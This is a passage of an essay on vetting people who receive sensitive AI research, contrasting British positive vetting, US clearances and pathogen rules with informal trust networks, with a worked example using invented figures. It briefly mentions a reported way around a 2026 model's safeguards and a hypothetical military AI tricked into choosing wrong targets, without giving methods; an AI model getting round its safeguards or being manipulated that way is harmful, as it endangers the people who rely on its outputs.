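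Until then, Britain had relied mainly on what became known as negative vetting, a search of MI5's files. Anyone with an empty file passed. Positive vetting added a questionnaire and interviews with the candidate and referees. A committee began considering it in April 1950, partly because Britain needed to convince the Americans that it could keep secrets. Ministers approved it that November for about 1,000 posts.

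Philby's case played no part in the decision, because nobody had yet found him out. He came under suspicion in 1951, when two of his friends, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to the Soviet Union. Some of the best evidence against him came in 1962 from Flora Solomon, an old friend, who reported that he had tried to recruit her in the 1930s. Personal connections had got Philby into MI6, and a personal connection also helped expose him, though Solomon had said nothing for about 25 years.

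### Two spies who passed

John Vassall was a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow in the mid-1950s. Soviet officers photographed him with other men and blackmailed him, since sex between men was then a crime in Britain. He returned to London, passed positive vetting and took a job in naval intelligence. He handed over documents until his arrest in 1962, while living in an expensive flat on a clerk's salary.

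Geoffrey Prime was also a spy before he was vetted. He offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1968, while serving with the Royal Air Force in Berlin, and then joined GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. He passed the positive vetting that GCHQ required for its staff and spied until he resigned in 1977. The police caught him in 1982 while investigating attacks on girls, and his wife then told them about his spying.

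Lomas's *Security, scandal and the Security Commission Report, 1981* reprints parts of an official review of vetting from December 1981, a few months before Prime's arrest. In it, the Security Commission, which investigated security failures, reported that "character defects" such as debt or heavy drinking, rather than political disloyalty, had caused every known leak to a hostile intelligence service since the previous review in 1961. Prime attributed his spying partly to an idealistic view of Soviet socialism, so the pattern may have held only for the spies the Commission knew about.

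Positive vetting was supposed to discover spies, and it missed both men, who were already working for the Soviet Union when investigators looked at them. These two failures don't show that it was useless, since it may have kept out others. The Commission's figures for refusals ranged from about 1 percent at the Atomic Energy Authority to 8 percent at GCHQ, but nobody knows how many of the people refused would have spied.

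### Criteria that others can check

Supporters of formal vetting can still make a strong case. It uses written criteria, so decisions depend less on charm. It gives strangers without influential friends a way in, and it can cover far more people than any author could know personally. The law can also punish those who betray a secret. A trust network that needs these things might do better to let the state choose its members.

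Written criteria are an improvement only if they measure something relevant. Britain's list in 1981 included significant financial difficulties, addiction, habitual crime, membership of a subversive organisation and homosexuality. Investigators could check most of these, but the bar on homosexuality shows how a criterion can defeat its own purpose. The Security Commission recommended keeping it in the Diplomatic Service because homosexual staff might be blackmailed. According to Lomas, Foreign Office reviews from 1984 onward acknowledged that the bar made these staff easier to blackmail because it led them to hide their sexuality. Between 1979 and 1986, 35 Foreign Office officials lost their vetting certificates, 11 of them for homosexuality. The government ended the bar in 1991.

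An AI company could make the same mistake by dismissing any engineer who admitted having friends at a rival company. Engineers would then keep such friendships secret, and a rival who discovered one could threaten to reveal it.

The British list included nothing about whether a scientist could recognise a dangerous result, and American clearances don't assess this either. Clearances test loyalty to the country, so they don't help an author keep a cheap training method away from every AI company. She would learn more about an engineer's aims by asking one of his former colleagues what he had said about racing to advance AI.

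Positive vetting also always relied on personal acquaintance, because investigators interviewed referees and depended on what they were willing to say about the candidate. An investigator can ask better questions than a friend would and check the answers against records. But Fuchs's clearance had rested partly on the word of Peierls, who honestly misjudged him.

### Fairness to outsiders

Formal vetting is fairer to people with no connections, but it can be much harsher to people born abroad. Boris Davison was a British national who had grown up in Russia and worked at Harwell, and his parents still lived in the Soviet Union. MI5 feared that Soviet officials might use them to pressure him. Its officers read his post, questioned his friends and interviewed him, and concluded that he was loyal. Fuchs, by then in prison for spying for the Soviet Union, told them that Davison was probably the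 most trustworthy person at Harwell.

Prime Minister Clement Attlee let Davison stay and accepted responsibility for the political consequences. Winston Churchill's government was less willing to take the risk, and Davison moved to a university in 1953. The *Daily Express* then reported that he had lost his job and his access to secrets. He was extremely upset and asked for an official statement that he was reliable, but Kassimeris and Price found no evidence that he got one.

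Peierls also suffered, although MI5 judged that he was not a security risk. In 1957 Harwell told him that he could no longer see classified documents as a consultant, citing administrative convenience. The real reason was American suspicion, based partly on his friendship with Fuchs. He resigned and did not return until 1963. In all, the government moved 12 people between the Fuchs case and 1964 because they were foreign-born, had relatives behind the Iron Curtain, or both.

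The wife of another foreign-born scientist said years later that she had been secretly pleased when Burgess, Maclean and Philby turned out to be spies, because they were thoroughly British. Birthplace is easy to check, but a rule based on it would have excluded Davison and admitted Philby.

Such a rule would be especially damaging in AI. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, only about 37 percent had taken their first degree in the United States, and about 38 percent in China. MacroPolo used the country of first degree as a proxy for nationality, and some of these researchers have since become American citizens. But even if half of those who took their first degree abroad had become citizens, nearly a third of the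 researchers in this group at American institutions would normally be ineligible for a clearance.

A formal process doesn't necessarily let people correct mistakes either. In 1980, British officials made nearly 300,000 negative vetting checks, usually in secret, and MI5 gave an adverse assessment in 540 cases. The Security Commission conceded that MI5 might occasionally confuse one person with another, and that people could point this out if they were told why they had failed. But it wanted to keep the checks secret to protect MI5's sources. An applicant rejected because he shared a name with a Communist had no more chance to correct the mistake than someone dropped from an informal network without explanation.

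### Scale and delay

The number of AI researchers is not a serious obstacle to formal vetting. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people do work that matters to the most advanced AI. If there were 40,000, clearing them all would add about 1 percent to the four million Americans who already hold clearances.

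Delay is a bigger problem. Positive vetting took three months or more on average, and the Security Commission reported that agencies could lose recruits with scarce skills to other jobs during the wait. If 10 percent of the remaining candidates for an AI security job accept another offer each month, 27 percent will have gone after three months and 57 percent after eight, which is about how long a contractor's employee now waits for an American Top Secret clearance. The best candidates probably get the most offers, so the employer would lose a larger share of them.

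Formal vetting also tends to spread. Positive vetting was meant for about 1,000 posts, but it covered 27,000 by 1961 and 68,000 by the time of the Commission's report. Each investigation then cost about £700 in fieldwork alone. The Commission had a strong impression that departments demanded vetting for posts that didn't need it. Officials may be blamed if too little vetting lets in a spy, but they are seldom blamed for demanding too much.

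By contrast, an informal network rarely grows large enough to include everyone who could help, but its members can bring in a new person the same day.

### Penalties, and a government that takes sides

A government can punish betrayal more severely than a group of friends can. But it would have to classify a training method before it could use the penalties for leaking classified information against someone who leaked it. It would then also decide who may read the research, including whether its author can share it with a colleague abroad.

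The US government gave a preview of this kind of control on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, attributes the order to the Commerce Department. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had presumably helped build the models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for everyone.

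The order was formal but involved no vetting. It divided people by nationality alone, so a British engineer who had worked at Anthropic for five years lost access, as did a hacker in Moscow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that account for users' nationality.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had read an analysis of the research by Amazon, also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. That check wasn't wholly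 independent either, because Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the government, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI didn't name them. President Trump had signed an order earlier that month for voluntary reviews of advanced models before release, but officials hadn't finished working out how they would operate, so another company seeking access couldn't have looked up what it had to prove. OpenAI said this arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default.

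These lists were quick to draw up, and the authorities may have been right to be cautious about models that find software flaws so well. The restrictions didn't last, and by August Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 inside security products. But neither case shows the advantages that supporters claim for formal vetting, because outsiders couldn't check the criteria and the people excluded had no obvious way to appeal.

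The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist. Anthropic had sued. Nobody has shown that the June order was a punishment. LBC reported that Anthropic's relations with parts of the government had been improving, and officials soon restricted OpenAI too, though they had no comparable dispute with it. But Anthropic couldn't easily rule out punishment, because it hadn't been told the reasons for the order in detail.

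Suppose a researcher finds that an AI system the army has just bought can be tricked into choosing the wrong target. She wants to warn engineers at other companies that use the same model, but doing so would embarrass the army. If she can share the result only with people the government approves, the government can avoid the embarrassment by approving nobody. It may have good reason to refuse, since an enemy could also use the flaw, but she and her colleagues can't tell whether it refused for security or to avoid embarrassment.

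### Proposals for AI companies

Some security specialists want to bring clearances into AI companies anyway. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society where progress would do most for AI security. Enhanced government background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

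The proposal combines facility and personnel clearances. A facility clearance is government approval for a company to handle classified material, and the company needs a security officer to run the system. Personnel clearances cover individual staff. Gekker and colleagues recommend rechecking people periodically, or when their access changes significantly, and telling them only what their work requires. They also suggest lighter versions, in which the government could check AI researchers for links to foreign intelligence services without giving them a formal clearance, or companies could run their own tiers of access.

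Gekker and colleagues argue that ordinary background checks can't detect someone who is being paid or pressured by a foreign government. They point to North Koreans who got American jobs with stolen identities and to a former Google engineer who was indicted in 2024 and has since been convicted of stealing AI secrets. These cases show that ordinary checks fail, but not that security clearances would have worked. A thorough identity check would probably have stopped the North Koreans, but catching the engineer might have required monitoring him after he was hired. Gekker and colleagues concede that overly strict rules could slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people.

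Lighter checks have a practical advantage for a trust network because the government supplies one fact and somebody else decides what to do with it. A company that knows an engineer has no hidden foreign employer, for example, can still let his colleagues judge whether he talks too much. But if the government won't explain an adverse finding, the company has little choice but to obey, which is how Peierls lost his access.

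Scher's proposals go further and mostly don't require judging whether a researcher is trustworthy. Scher, who works at MIRI, considers how countries could enforce an international agreement to stop research that makes AI more powerful. His 28 mechanisms include interviews with researchers, inspectors' software on work devices, and secured workplaces that ban phones. Researchers doing work close to the forbidden kind would register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. Full-time auditors would work inside AI companies, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

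This approach would catch someone whose character had seemed perfect, if he broke the rules where inspectors could see him. But a lot of research needs little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new techniques behind two advanced models were developed with fewer than eight top-end chips or their equivalent, too few for any known method to detect reliably. He expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. Inspectors would therefore still depend on someone who knew the researcher, noticed something and decided to speak up, as Solomon eventually did about Philby.

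Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A protected phone line for whistleblowers carries little risk of this, but software that records everything a researcher types would make it much easier for officials to find critics.

### The rules for dangerous pathogens

American laboratories that work with the most dangerous germs and toxins already vet people in a way that falls between a security clearance and a friend's recommendation. After letters containing anthrax killed five people and sickened 17 others in 2001, Congress barred certain people from handling these materials, which the law calls select agents. They include people who have been convicted of a serious crime or face a charge for one, use drugs unlawfully, have been committed to a mental institution, or were dishonourably discharged from the armed forces.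 People who are in the country illegally are also barred, as are most citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism.

The laboratory must first say that a person needs access. The FBI then checks the person against its records, and must repeat the check every few years. Investigators don't interview former neighbours or assess the applicant's allegiance, so the check is much cheaper and faster than a clearance, and most foreign scientists can pass it. Because the grounds for rejection are mainly specific facts, somebody rejected by mistake can show, for example, that a conviction belonged to another person.

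But a dangerous person may have done none of the things on the list. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters. He had worked there for about two decades and had a security clearance. After the new rules came in, he kept his access to anthrax for years while the FBI looked for the culprit.

Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. Psychiatrists and other experts who reviewed his medical records reported in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him. He had told therapists about disturbing plans and had given the army permission to see such records, so it could have followed up. If the FBI was right about him,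 people who knew him well had the information that mattered, and the formal vetting didn't collect it.

The case seemed to call for a personnel reliability programme, like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. Such programmes add medical and psychological assessments and require supervisors to watch for worrying changes. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether every laboratory with select agents should have such a programme.

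In 2009 the board advised against a national programme. It found little evidence that such assessments can predict who will misuse a pathogen, and it feared that the burden would drive good scientists out of the field. The assessments also have the same problem as the polygraph, which is that false alarms far outnumber real threats when the threats are rare. If one scientist in 10,000 is dangerous and an assessment wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will flag about 500 harmless people for each dangerous one, even if it catches every dangerous one. The board preferred to strengthen what laboratories already did, by checking references properly and building a culture in which staff report worrying behaviour.

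The government didn't entirely take this advice. Since 2012, laboratories have had to assess the suitability of anyone who works with the most dangerous agents, both before they start and while they have access. Because the laboratory makes the assessment, people who see the scientist every day contribute to it. That is probably better than having a distant adjudicator read a file, although a laboratory has reasons to overlook problems in a scientist who brings in large grants.

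A laboratory can deny someone it no longer trusts access to its stored samples, but an AI researcher who loses access still remembers the method. For AI, a list of disqualifying facts would therefore be useful mainly before anything is shared. It could include a proven theft of secrets, a false identity, or an undisclosed job with a rival company or foreign government. These facts can be checked and don't depend on where a person was born.

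### Using both

Formal checks and personal knowledge tend to miss different people, so combining them should work better than either alone. Suppose 1,000 people want to join a trust network. Ten secretly work for a rival, 50 would gossip, and the other 940 are trustworthy. A background check finds eight of the ten agents but only five of the gossips, while colleagues notice 30 of the gossips but only one agent. Each method also wrongly rejects 5 percent of the trustworthy people, and their errors are independent. These figures are invented and overstate how well the background check would work.

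| Who gets in | Untrustworthy people admitted | Trustworthy people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who passes the background check | 47 | 47 |
| Anyone their colleagues approve | 29 | 47 |
| Only people who pass both | 20 | 92 |
| Anyone who passes either | 56 | 2 |

Requiring both formal vetting and informal trust lets in the fewest untrustworthy people, but it also turns away the largest number of trustworthy ones. Accepting either one admits 56 of the 60 people the network wanted to keep out, though it may seem fairer to outsiders. A spy can win members' trust through charm, and a gossip can pass formal vetting with a clean record. A network that needs to be strict should therefore require both, and find a way for outsiders to become known to its members.

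Formal vetting could include a trial period. An outsider who passes the background check would spend a few weeks working with two members on something confidential that would do little harm if it leaked, such as a flaw that is about to be made public. The members could see whether she asks before forwarding a draft and whether she notices which details are sensitive. Someone planning to misuse information later could also behave well during the trial, so the network would still need to limit members' access to what they need for their work. But the trial would give someone without friends in the field a way to provide the kind of evidence that friends usually provide, and it would cost less than three years of conference travel.

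An independent nonprofit could do the background check instead of a government. It could confirm a candidate's identity, employer and funding, as IBBIS already does for people who want the data from Horvitz's toxin study. It would tell both the author and the candidate whether it had found any of the listed disqualifying facts, so that the candidate could correct a mistake. The nonprofit couldn't search secret intelligence files, so it would probably miss a well-prepared spy. That may be reason enough to use government clearances, despite their drawbacks, for research that could help somebody make a weapon. An author sharing a cheaper training method may reasonably prefer a body with no stake in the AI race.

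Some of Scher's measures could also help without an international agreement. A second member could review papers before publication, which would catch accidental disclosures, such as a chart of training costs that reveals a secret. Every few months, several people from different teams could sign a statement that nobody has used shared results for a forbidden purpose. A group determined to lie would sign it anyway, but if one engineer refused, the others would have a reason to ask why.

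Suppose an engineer in Nairobi has found a weakness in a widely used model. She isn't American and has no sponsor, so she can't get a US security clearance, and she knows nobody in the network. Under a scheme that combines formal checks with personal trust, a nonprofit confirms within a week who she is and who pays her. She then spends a month testing an old flaw with two members, who find that she is careful and better at the work than they are. An author repairing a similar weakness sends her the part of the problem she can help with and adds her to the access list.
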